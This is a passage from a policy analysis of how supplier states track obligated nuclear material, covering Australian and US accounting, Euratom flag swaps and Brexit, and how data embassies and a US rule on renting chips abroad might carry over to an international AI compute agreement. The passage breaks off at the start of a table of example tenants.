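The supplier keeps a ledger of the conditions and decides on requests for consent. The ledger shows how much material the conditions cover and which government holds it, but not necessarily which building it is in.

Of the four tasks of attribution, the state that holds the material therefore does the reporting and most of the supervising. It also answers for a breach. Under the agreement between Australia and Euratom, each side is responsible to the other for ensuring that the companies it has authorized comply. This goes further than the general law of state responsibility. If one side breaks an important term, the two must first consult and set a deadline for correcting the breach. If that fails, the other side can suspend cooperation and demand its material back, and either side can take a dispute to binding arbitration.

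Suppliers in some cases measure obligated material to the gram, but these agreements do not cap the total that a state may hold. A country that follows the conditions can accumulate as much Australian uranium as it can buy.

### How Australia checks its balances

Australia approves each shipment, notifies the receiving authority and waits for confirmation that the uranium has arrived. In 2021 it did this for all 40 shipments of concentrate. Each partner that holds Australian-obligated material sends regular reports. ASNO compares them with shipping papers and with its own calculations of how much the plants should have lost in processing and how much the reactors should have consumed or produced. Its officials also visit their counterparts to reconcile their records, although the pandemic stopped the visits for a time.

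These checks should catch many errors and any large gap between two countries' records. They are weaker against a government that reports false but consistent figures, because ASNO depends mainly on what its partners tell it and on the IAEA's conclusions about each country. ASNO used reports and other information from those partners to conclude that all Australian-obligated material remained in peaceful use in 2021.

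ASNO's published balance for the end of 2023 probably contains at least one error, because its categories add up to 10 tonnes more than its total. The likely cause is the entry for separated plutonium, which is 11.1 tonnes, up from 1.5 two years earlier. An entry of 1.1 would make the sum correct. Ten tonnes is a large discrepancy for weapon-usable material, since the strictest level of the IAEA's security guidelines applies from 2 kg of separated plutonium.

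In 2023, ASNO began working with several partners on a common reporting format and on machine-readable reports. It described the existing process as labor-intensive and hoped to reduce human error.

A supplier may also have to keep accounting for material after trade has stopped. Australia has banned uranium transfers to Russia since 2014, but at the end of 2023 its accounts still listed Russia as holding Australian-obligated depleted uranium. The ban stopped new shipments, but the old material remained there and Australia still had an interest in it. Bermuda was in a similar position with its aircraft, except that Australia had never been responsible for supervising the uranium.

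### What the United States could not locate

The GAO review found that American agencies could not fully account for US nuclear material abroad. The best-known figure comes from 1993, after Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report where exported highly enriched uranium was and how its holders had used it. Of an estimated 17,500 kg overseas, the agencies could verify the location of 1,160 kg, or about 7%.

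The other 93% was not necessarily missing. The agencies had only 90 days, in which they compared their estimates with those of foreign holders. The estimates matched in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight the partner did not reply in time. The greater failure was that nobody completed the comparison. When GAO looked again in 2011, it found no sign that the agencies had updated it.

The main American database recorded exports accurately but could not show what happened to the material after export, because the agencies did not collect information on what foreign reactors had burned or produced. Most 123 agreements let the United States ask for an inventory. It asked only five partners for one every year, although it had 27 agreements in force.

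Even those five annual reports varied greatly in detail. Japan's was 69 pages long, while Euratom's was one page and gave only a combined total for its 27 member states. The United States could see from that total how much US-obligated material was in the European Union, but not which countries or plants held it.

The agencies thought annual reconciliations with every partner were unnecessary because partners had given written assurances before each transfer and the IAEA was already inspecting. More detailed reporting would also have burdened the United States, because the agreements are reciprocal. If the United States and Australia exchanged reports on each facility, Australia would have to report on a few sites and the United States on hundreds.

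The agencies had a reasonable point about diversion, since an IAEA inspector who finds plutonium missing will raise the alarm whatever obligations it carries. But the IAEA cannot help the United States find its own material to check that the material is secure or to demand its return. Australia also shows that reconciling with every partner is feasible, though it mainly exports and so has far less foreign material to report on.

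Security was even harder to check, because the agreements require partners to protect US material but give American officials no right to enter the sites. Partners allowed 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, and the visiting teams found that security met international guidelines only about half the time.

### What has changed since 2011

The United States completed an initial inventory of its highly enriched uranium abroad in 2013. By June 2017 the Department of Energy had begun to reconcile its plutonium records, a task it expected to take several years. According to a later GAO review, the department had earlier called such an inventory impractical and unwarranted.

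Other recommendations were not carried out. GAO closed its request for facility-by-facility reports after finding in 2016 that the agencies had not acted on it, and closed its request for a central database of material overseas for the same reason. The State Department did not seek access rights in new agreements because it did not believe partners would accept them. Because the agreements are reciprocal, the United States might also have had to open its own sites.

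Progress on visits is harder to judge. The agencies reported that by 2014 they had visited all the sites with the most sensitive US material "to the extent practicable". A year later, GAO found that American teams had not visited 11 foreign sites, together holding more than 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium, in over 20 years, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015). The Department of Energy blamed political obstacles, including access. An obligation evidently does not give inspectors access to a site unless the host state has agreed to it.

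### India and the right to a report

A supplier has more leverage before it ships anything. Australia and India signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in September 2014, but Australia could not begin exports until their authorities settled how to account for the uranium. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, explained in The Wire's *India, Australia Unlock Uranium Trade After 11-Year Wait* that they had concluded an earlier arrangement but could not put it into practice because they did not fully agree on what India would report. The two governments announced a new arrangement on July 9, 2026.

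MP-IDSA attributes part of the difficulty to Indian reactors mixing uranium from several countries. Proportionality provides a way to divide up the resulting plutonium, but India still had to agree to do the calculation and give Australia the result. According to Davenport (2026), in *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*, neither government has published how the new accounts will work, so outsiders cannot tell which side conceded.

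The reports matter more in India than in most countries because India has nuclear weapons, has not joined the NPT, and has IAEA safeguards on only certain civil facilities. Uranium moved between plants in Japan would still be under IAEA safeguards, but in India it could leave them, so Australia has more need of its own account.

Even if perfect accounts showed that India had used every kilogram of Australian-obligated uranium peacefully, Australia's sale might still have helped India's military program. India fuels eight reactors outside IAEA safeguards with uranium from its own limited reserves, and uses imported uranium in reactors under safeguards. The more it imports for the safeguarded reactors, the more of its own uranium it can keep for purposes that no supplier controls, including weapons.

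## Obligation exchanges and pooled accounts in Euratom and the United Kingdom

An obligation exchange, known informally as a "flag swap", switches suppliers' conditions between batches of uranium. If a company has Australian-obligated uranium at one plant and the same quantity of Canadian-obligated uranium at another, it can ask to swap the two sets of conditions. Canada's conditions then apply at the first plant and Australia's at the second, although neither batch has moved or changed owner.

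Obligation exchanges rely on the equivalence rule. An enrichment plant has to apply this rule because its uranium mixes, but an operator making an exchange applies it by choice, and the two batches may be in numbered containers hundreds of kilometers apart.

### Why operators swap

Many obligation exchanges simplify records. A reactor operator may have Australian-obligated uranium in several fuel elements (bundles of fuel rods) that also contain uranium from elsewhere. The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* explains that the operator may gather the whole Australian share into one element and then track only that one. Companies that reprocess spent fuel also ask for fuel with a single set of obligations, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015).

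Other swaps avoid transport. Suppose one power company has uranium in France but has booked enrichment in the United States, while another has uranium in Canada and has booked enrichment in Germany. If they trade ownership of the uranium, neither has to ship it across the Atlantic. The industry uses several kinds of swap, which differ in what the companies exchange.

| Swap | What the companies exchange | What stays the same |
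|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Title to the two batches | Each batch's location, obligations and origin |
| Obligation | The suppliers' conditions on the two batches | Each batch's owner, location and origin |
| Location | Title and conditions together, so each company has the same kind of uranium in a new place | Each batch's physical location and origin |
| Form | Title to uranium at different stages, such as ore concentrate for hexafluoride, with one side paying for the processing | Each batch's location, obligations and origin |

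The origin of a batch of uranium, meaning the country where it was mined, is separate from its obligations. Authorities generally do not let companies swap origins, because some trade restrictions depend on origin. In 2015 the EU applied the same limits to Russian uranium whether a power company had bought it directly or acquired it through a swap.

### One exchange between two plants

Suppose a power company keeps uranium dioxide powder, enriched to 4.5% uranium-235, at fuel plants in Sweden and Spain. It wants the Swedish plant to make a full load of reactor fuel that carries no Australian conditions, so it exchanges the obligations on 2,000 kg of powder in Sweden for those on 2,000 kg in Spain.

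| | Sweden (kg) | Spain (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-obligated, before | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Canadian-obligated, before | 8,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Australian-obligated, after | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Canadian-obligated, after | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |

Each plant has as much uranium as before, and each supplier's total is the same. Australia's conditions still cover 5,000 kg, containing 225 kg of uranium-235, but the uranium they cover is now all in Spain.

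Two quantities are equivalent only if they are in the same category, such as low-enriched uranium, and contain the same amount of uranium-235, so equal weight is not enough. If the Spanish powder were enriched to 4%, the company would need 2,250 kg of it to match the 90 kg of uranium-235 in the Swedish batch (90 / 0.04). Australia might still refuse, because an exchange must not transfer its conditions to lower-quality material.

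Plutonium needs a further test because its isotopes differ in their value as fuel. Under the UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024), officials take that value into account, so the operator has to declare the isotopic composition of each batch. They also ask whether the material is fresh, irradiated or waste, since uranium in spent fuel is much harder to use than the same mass of uranium in fresh powder.

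### Exchanges within and across jurisdictions

The exchange between Sweden and Spain is internal, because Euratom counts as a single jurisdiction for nuclear material. Internal exchanges are common, and Australia, Canada and the United States have agreed in advance to exchanges within the EU and the United States. The World Nuclear Association understood in 2015 that companies in the United States could exchange obligations on uranium of identical enrichment and report the exchange afterward, but needed prior approval if the enrichments differed.

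An exchange between Spain and South Korea would be international, so the safeguards authorities in both places and the supplier states would have to consent. According to a 2011 report by an Australian parliamentary committee, Australia and Euratom agreed on arrangements for such exchanges in 1993, and their current agreement was to replace those arrangements. No international exchange had involved Australian-obligated material by the time of an Australian Senate report in 1997, though Australia had received one application.

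International exchanges were still very rare in 2015. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, blamed slow and unpredictable procedures. It argued that governments should consent automatically whenever companies could lawfully get the same result by trading ownership and shipping the uranium. Automatic consent would spare companies the cost and risk of transport, but suppliers could no longer review each case. They have some reason to want that review, because an international exchange puts material that carries their conditions under a different government's supervision.

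### How Euratom keeps the accounts

Euratom has the same 27 member states as the EU and makes agreements with suppliers in its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps the accounts. Euratom's founding treaty requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts civil material from its intended use and that operators respect the conditions Euratom has accepted from suppliers.

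The European Commission adopted the current rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), on May 26, 2025. The regulation entered into force on July 6 and replaced one from 2005, according to the European Commission (2025). It binds operators directly, so a fuel plant in Sweden reports to the Commission without going through the Swedish government.

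The unit of accounting is the material balance area, a plant or part of one where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. Within each area, the operator records every supplier's conditions using a code from the Commission. Reports give quantities in grams and are normally due within 15 days of the end of each month. The operator also takes a physical inventory every calendar year and reports any difference from the books. Material with different codes may be mixed in the same tank unless a supplier's agreement forbids it.

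To exchange obligations, an operator files the form in Annex XVI of the regulation, which has applied since December 16, 2025. For the exchange above, the company would identify both plants, propose a date and justify the request. It would list the batches with their weight, uranium-235 content, enrichment and chemical composition. Every batch must have the same composition and physical form. The company would also have to state what it planned to do with the material afterward.

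The Commission checks the request against the equivalence criteria in the relevant agreements, here those with Australia and Canada, and can set further conditions. It replies within "an agreed timeframe", but the regulation sets no fixed deadline, so operators may still find it hard to plan around an exchange.

Under this system, a supplier deals with one authority instead of many national ones. Australia does not need separate accounts with Sweden and Spain, or to process an entry each time a batch moves between them. But it relies on the Commission to tell it where its obligations are. The United States was in the same position when Euratom sent it a one-page total for all the member states.

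### Pool accounting in British guidance

Tracking obligations container by container is laborious at a large site, and British authorities allow some operators to track them for a pool of material instead. The operator records how much of the pool carries each supplier's conditions.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the energy ministry decide case by case whether to allow a pool, and consult the supplier country when necessary. A pool can cover one or more material balance areas. It usually contains a single category of material in a single state, such as unirradiated natural uranium.

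In Britain, code S marks Australian-obligated material, code C marks Canadian-obligated material, and code T marks Australian uranium enriched in the United States, which carries both countries' conditions. Suppose a British store receives 40 tonnes of natural uranium under code S and 60 tonnes under code C. The operator removes the codes from the individual batches as they enter and adds the quantities to the pool's ledger. The operator later ships 30 tonnes and records them as code C.

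| | Code S (tonnes) | Code C (tonnes) | Total in the store (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the deliveries | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| After the shipment | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The operator does not have to show that the 30 tonnes it shipped were among the 60 that arrived with Canadian conditions. But the amounts recorded under the codes must always add up to the material physically present, and ONR may require a summary of the whole pool at the end of each month. If the operator processes the uranium as well as storing it, proportionality applies, so it can't put all the processing losses on one supplier's account.

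Exchanges between containers in the same pool are unnecessary because no container has an obligation of its own. For the same reason, nobody can identify a particular container as Australian while it is in the pool. Australia would probably accept that for drums of natural uranium in a store. It has more reason to object to pooling separated plutonium, because it needs to know who will use each batch and for what.

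Euratom also allows pools if the Commission approves them in advance and receives a monthly report of the balance under each code. The Commission can withdraw its approval if the operator breaks the conditions. The Commission's 2005 guidelines still help operators apply the rules until it adopts new ones, according to a Council of the European Union document.

### Dividing the Australian account after Brexit

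Australian-obligated material in Britain was part of Euratom's account until Britain's transition out of Euratom ended on December 31, 2020. Australia then needed a separate account with the British government. The two countries had signed their own nuclear cooperation agreement on August 21, 2018, which made the British government responsible to Australia for the material and added an Australian code to Britain's new accounting system.

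Obligations were divided according to where the material was. UK government guidance applies the same principle to obligations that Euratom had agreed with other countries, such as Ukraine, so Britain continues to honor them for items that were on its territory when the transition ended. Suppose Euratom's account had included 100 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium, of which 20 were in Britain. After the split, Britain would account for 20 tonnes and Euratom for 80, and nobody would have to move any uranium. If a German power company owned some of the 20 tonnes, that uranium would still go on Britain's account.

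Dividing an account this way requires records for each site. A single total for all of Euratom would not have shown what Britain held, so the two sides would have had to negotiate Britain's share or recount the material.

Before the split, an exchange between a British plant and a French one was internal to Euratom. It is now international, so it needs consent on both sides of the Channel and from any supplier whose obligations it moves. A company that exports Australian-obligated material from Britain must also send ONR the final details within five days.

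### What the Australian Senate heard about swaps

Exchanges were controversial in Australia long before Brexit. A Senate committee took evidence on them for the Parliament of Australia's *Uranium Mining and Milling in Australia* (1997), and much of the argument concerned one case from the 1980s.

In 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German nuclear company Nukem had used flag swaps to get around Australian controls, most importantly the requirement for Australia's consent to enrich uranium above 20%. The magazine also alleged that Euratom was laundering South African uranium through swaps, and that Australia's conditions had been applied to "phantom" material.

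John Kerin, the Australian minister responsible, replied that the companies had met the relevant conditions. The uranium enriched above 20% was under American safeguards after an exchange, and an equivalent quantity of other material remained under Australian safeguards. The exchange took place entirely within Euratom, where the agreement allowed it. Euratom was also free to buy South African or Namibian uranium and use it in internal exchanges. Kerin said that nobody had substantiated the claim about phantom material.

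According to the Parliament of Australia, Peter Milton told the committee that the exchange showed how easily companies could fool Australia's safeguards office. Friends of the Earth Sydney argued that, through equivalence and Euratom's pool, atoms of Australian uranium could and did enter the French and British weapons cycles. The Australian authorities rejected that claim.

Suppose France has 100 kg of Australian-obligated uranium and 100 kg of identical uranium with no supplier restrictions. After an obligation exchange, France may lawfully use the uranium that came from Australia for military purposes but must keep the other 100 kg in civil use. Australia's assurance, which rests on bookkeeping, then applies to uranium it did not supply.

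The government answered such worries about nuclear accounting in general by comparing it with bank deposits. The comparison works for the atoms themselves. In the French example, 100 kg is available for weapons and 100 kg is not, whichever batch came from Australia. Keeping the Australian atoms out of a warhead would make Australia's involvement less direct but would not reduce the number of warheads France could build.

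The comparison with a bank also depends on the bank having the money. An exchange is worthless to Australia if the material that takes on Australia's conditions does not exist, which is why the allegation about phantom uranium was serious. Australia does not count the material, so it has to rely on Euratom's physical inventories and inspections, which are the equivalent of a bank audit.

The bank analogy fails for conditions on use. A depositor has no say in what the bank does with particular notes, but Australia has a right to decide whether Australian-obligated uranium may be enriched above 20%. In the 1988 case, as Kerin described it, the exchange moved the Australian obligation to other material before that right could affect the enrichment. Australia's balance did not change, but Australia lost its say over the one batch for which its consent mattered.

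A better comparison is a donor who gives money to a hospital on condition that none of it pays for a new parking lot. The hospital builds the parking lot with other money and spends the donation on nurses' pay. It has kept its promise, but the donor has not stopped it from building the parking lot. Defenders of swaps could answer that the donor never had a right to control the hospital's other money. Similarly, Nukem could have sent US-obligated uranium to the enrichment plant by truck, and Australia could not have objected.

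That answer is strong when suitable material under other conditions is readily available. When it is scarce or far away, Australia's veto has some effect, and an easy exchange removes it. The outcome also depends on whose conditions replace Australia's. In 1988 they were American, and the United States has strict rules of its own. If the uranium had carried no supplier's conditions, no supplier would have had a say in the enrichment.

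The committee concluded that equivalence and proportionality were the only practical basis for controlling Australian uranium abroad, and that it would need much more evidence to call equivalence a loophole. It added that the more uranium Australia's safeguards cover, the less is available for military use. This holds if the total supply of uranium is fixed, but exports add to it. Exports can also free other uranium for weapons, as in India's case. The Australian Conservation Foundation raised this objection in 2011 to sales to nuclear-weapon states.

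The World Nuclear Association has proposed refusing any exchange that reduces the quantity or quality of material under the strictest obligations. That rule would probably have allowed the 1988 exchange, because an equivalent quantity stayed under Australian conditions. To protect its veto, a supplier needs to know what the operator intends to do next, and Euratom's request form now requires the operator to disclose this. The Commission could then refuse an exchange whose main purpose is to avoid asking for consent. An AI agreement would need the same safeguard if it let companies swap conditions between clusters.

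## Data embassies: a host state that limits its own authority

A data embassy is the closest existing arrangement to a data center under a foreign flag. The host state gives up some of its legal and police authority over a room of servers so that another state, the guest, can keep data there under its own control. By contrast, when Australian uranium reaches a fuel plant in Sweden, Swedish law applies to the building and Swedish police can enter it.

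Estonia set up the first data embassy. Cyberattacks in 2007 had knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, according to *Data embassies* in Internet Policy Review. The government wanted copies of its records where an attack at home could not reach them, and at first its diplomats carried hard drives to Estonian embassies abroad (Allan, 2026, *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*).

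The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects embassy buildings and archives, but a host state might not give the same protection to servers kept outside an embassy. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains that Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this in court, so it negotiated a separate agreement with Luxembourg.

### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

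The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed the data embassy agreement on June 20, 2017. Luxembourg leases Estonia a room in a government-owned data center, and Estonia installs its own equipment there. The room is for backups of ten sets of records, including the population, land and business registries, court files and the treasury's information system, according to e-Estonia (2020). The Estonian Information System Authority is responsible for security, according to OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government.

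Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published the text with the government's explanatory note as *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017). Article 3 makes the premises inviolable, so no Luxembourg official, including police and judges, may enter without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes that approval only in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, so a company that won a lawsuit against Estonia could not have the servers seized. The data count as Estonian state archives. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the data embassy's communications, and Estonia may encrypt them as it likes.

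Luxembourg must still supply the room in full working order and guard it as well as it guards its own premises. If communications fail, it must give the room the same priority it gives a foreign embassy.

The two governments must first try to settle any dispute by negotiation. If negotiation fails, the dispute goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each side appoints one, and those two choose a third who is a national of neither country. If the appointments take longer than three months, either government can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make them.

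Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment to Estonia's authorized representative and nobody else. If Luxembourg cannot tell who that is, for example because another country has occupied Estonia, it must protect the archives as it would its own until a legal representative of Estonia can take them.

Under the agreement, Luxembourg gives up most of its power to enforce its law in the server room, but much less of its power to make law for it. The room remains part of Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's law applies to the agreement where international and European Union law leave gaps. Estonia therefore has less than Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, claimed when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". According to the explanatory note, the data center is not legally an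 embassy, the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, and no individual receives immunity. Luxembourg could therefore prosecute an Estonian technician for a crime in the room, but its police would need Estonia's permission to search for evidence there.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Estonia wanted a safe place for its own records, while Saudi Arabia wants to attract other countries' data and computing as a business. On April 14, 2025, the Saudi communications regulator, CST, opened a one-month public consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law (CST, 2025). A "hub" is a data center in the kingdom, or a physically separate and clearly marked part of one. The draft mentions AI only in its title, according to O'Connell's *KSA*, but hubs could host applications and services as well as stored data.

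Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) compares the three kinds of hub in the draft law.

| Hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies to the hosted data and services | What the foreign state must agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The guest country's government | The guest country's | A bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | An approved operator and its subscribers | The guest country's | A bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia |
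| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi-based provider | That of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Nothing, though Saudi Arabia must approve the state |

A private hub most resembles Estonia's room in Luxembourg, but its protection could extend to staff as well as premises and data. In return, the guest country takes full responsibility for running the hub. It must follow international law and not harm Saudi infrastructure, according to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency.

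An extended hub involves a company as well as two governments. If an American cloud provider opened one under an agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia, American law would apply inside the hub. The United States would have to guarantee that the provider obeyed the relevant laws and followed international best practice in data protection, cybersecurity and data-center services, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The two governments would divide the responsibilities in a specific agreement, as under Article 83 bis.

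In a virtual hub, the applicable law depends on the customer. If a German hospital rented servers from a Saudi provider, German law would govern its files and programs, and a German court could order the provider to preserve them or hand them over. Saudi authorities would help enforce a final order. They could still intervene if they reasonably thought hosting or processing the material might harm Saudi Arabia or any other state.

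Because the test is the customer's domicile or place of incorporation, a developer might be able to have a more convenient country's law apply by renting through a subsidiary there. The draft limits this choice by requiring Saudi Arabia to approve each foreign state, but the subsidiary's ultimate parent could still have its seat in another country.

Saudi Arabia would have much broader power to end these arrangements than Luxembourg has. Its Council of Ministers could cancel any agreement or approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. Al Tamimi reports that a virtual hub would then keep its protections for a transitional period, such as 120 days, and the other two kinds would keep theirs for as long as the bilateral agreement specified. Pinsent Masons describes the 120 days as a minimum for every kind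 of hub. A guest that had moved thousands of AI chips to Saudi Arabia might have about four months to move its work elsewhere, compared with two years in Luxembourg.

### Few embassies and many plans

The Saudi law was still a draft in late August 2026, when Internet Policy Review published its analysis. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted it since, and no guest country appears to have signed up for a hub.

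Bahrain went further in 2018 by passing a data embassy law that lets foreign law apply to data in designated cloud facilities, without a treaty for each country. For example, data held there can remain under Swiss law, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. India has explored having one in the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore has considered one in GIFT City, an Indian financial center.

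The consulting firm Gartner expects at least 15% of nations in volatile regions to have formal data embassy agreements by 2029. Only a few countries have one now (Davison, 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*). The existing agreements mostly protect records, and hosting large AI clusters this way is still largely a proposal.

### Protection from the host, or a duty to supervise?

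Neither arrangement was meant to carry out an agreement on AI, and both leave gaps in the four tasks of attribution.

The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg does not require either government to tell anyone else what is in the data embassy. The Saudi draft would have a national authority keep a register of hubs, the foreign states connected with them and the agreements that cover them. The register would help inspectors find the buildings, but they would also need to know how many chips each one holds. Neither text deals with counting chips, because neither limits how much computing a guest may do.

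The agreement with Luxembourg protects Estonia's control of its servers but does not oblige Estonia to supervise them for anyone else's benefit. The only restriction on use is Article 7, which forbids using the premises in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. Training a large AI model in a room meant for state backups would probably break that rule, but Luxembourg has no right to go in and check.

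The Saudi draft does more to assign supervision. The guest country would run a private hub itself and would have to guarantee that the operator of an extended hub complied with the law. If the guest country had written the AI agreement's limits into its own law, that guarantee might cover them too. But the guest country would give the guarantee to Saudi Arabia, so other parties to the AI agreement could not rely on it.

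According to Al Tamimi's summary of the rules for virtual hubs, the foreign state's authorities "shall exercise appropriate oversight, investigation and enforcement powers" over customer content. This content could include the programs a customer runs, and so perhaps the training of a model. The word "shall" is the language of duty, but Saudi Arabia cannot impose a duty on Germany by passing a law. Unless Germany had separately agreed to supervise its companies' work in the hub, it would be permitted but not obliged to do so.

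Responsibility for a breach depends on who operates the servers. An Estonian state agency operates the servers in Luxembourg, so what it does with them counts as Estonia's conduct under the ordinary law of state responsibility. The same would usually be true of a private hub run by a foreign government's ministry or agency. Extended and virtual hubs would mostly serve companies, so the AI agreement would need its own rule on who is responsible for what happens there.

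A guest state may have its own reasons to supervise. EnterpriseAM relayed Bloomberg's suggestion that the Saudi law could give the United States control over computing power in data embassies in Saudi Arabia, and so keep China from obtaining advanced military AI through Saudi companies. The United States would then be both guest state and supplier state, with more power over the chips than either role alone gives it. It would probably use that power first to protect its own interests, which may differ from those of the other parties to an AI agreement.

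### Why states want them

Daniel Nieto, a Gartner analyst quoted by Allan, points out that a government's backup in a foreign cloud region remains subject to the host's laws and warrants. This exposure is the main argument for data embassies. A small state that fears invasion or a disabling cyberattack can reasonably want stronger protection for the records that prove who its citizens are and who owns their homes.

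AI adds a second argument for data embassies, because many countries lack the land, power or capital to build large data centers quickly. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, named water and energy as constraints in a discussion at Davos in January 2026. The World Economic Forum argues that digital embassies would let such countries use computing power abroad without giving up control over it, and could narrow the gap between countries with AI infrastructure and those without.

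Internet Policy Review questions whether data embassies provide much control. Estonia depended on Microsoft and other private companies for its cloud technology, and Saudi Arabia plans to build on American chips, software and cloud platforms. A host's promise not to exercise its authority over the data does not bind the company that supplies the software, or that company's home government. It also does not protect the building from attack. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf region, halting airports and a stock market. These are good reasons to doubt that a data embassy makes a guest state independent, but it is still useful to a state that mainly wants to keep the host's police and courts away from its data.

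### Inspectors at the door

A host state can normally admit international inspectors and order a reluctant company to let them in. Luxembourg has promised not to do this for Estonia's data embassy. Inspectors who wanted to enter would have to ask Estonia, the state whose conduct they were checking.

Luxembourg could do little to help from outside. It would probably notice if a room meant for ten sets of records began to use as much electricity as an AI cluster, but the meter would not show what the machines were computing. The traffic might show this, but the agreement protects it. Luxembourg could go to arbitration or give its 24 months' notice, but a developer could finish training a model well before the notice period ended.

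A guest state can waive inviolability to let inspectors in. An AI agreement could require every party to consent in advance to inspections of any large cluster it controls abroad, and could forbid parties from hosting inviolable clusters for states that have not joined. The World Economic Forum's proposed framework for digital embassies includes independent audits, AI safety evaluations and a body such as a joint commission to review technical logs. The framework is meant to build trust between host and guest, but the two states could agree to share the same records with international inspectors.

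States would probably resist letting inspectors into rooms that hold tax files and court records. Drafters could avoid much of that conflict by barring AI chips from those rooms. A government could then store its archives in a room that no foreign official may enter, and rent its AI chips in another part of the building where inspectors have a right of entry.

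## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to restrict who may rent advanced AI chips in other countries. It did not first agree on terms with the governments there, as a state does with its host before setting up a data embassy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, published the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule already applies, although the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

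The bureau itself had left the gap. It advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, for a bill to close the gap (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) still described a bill as pending in the Senate on November 17.

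### A condition on the chip

The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear authority over cloud services. The November rule instead regulates the movement of chips. Its new section 744.24 requires a license to export advanced AI chips to a foreign data center, or to transfer them abroad, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

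In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. The bureau expects exporters and data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It decides license applications case by case.

The rule may cover more than the Senate version of the act, S. 3519. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes that version for covering only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, because a company could also train a model on a platform that the cloud provider manages. The rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which may include both kinds of service.

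### The threshold in chips

The license requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The version of Nvidia's H100 common in large clusters performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

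chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

A Chinese company would therefore reach the threshold with about 758 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times that much computing power at the end of 2025, so the rule covers much more than the few clusters that could train the largest models.

TPP measures how fast chips can work but not how much work they do. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold. One that rents 1,000 for ten days gets 240,000 chip-hours but exceeds it. An agreement that used TPP would not need to meter every rental, but TPP would be a poor guide to how much computing each tenant had done.

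Operators cannot always stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a customer has 500 H100s at one site and 500 at another, each site provides about 7.9 million units. If the sites are linked, the total of 15.8 million requires a license. The definition depends on how the machines work together, so it could presumably cover linked sites in two countries.

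Unlinked sites count separately toward the threshold. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of 100 such sites, 70,000 in all, without reaching it. The company would have trouble training one large model across those sites, but could more easily run finished models for users. The threshold may therefore hinder large training runs without limiting China's total use of rented chips.

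It is also unclear whose computing power the operator must add up. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together, but none would come close alone.

### Looking up to the ultimate parent

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor and rents H100s to five tenants. Section 744.24 would apply to each rental, considered separately, as follows.

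| Tenant | Its headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters | H100s | License needed |
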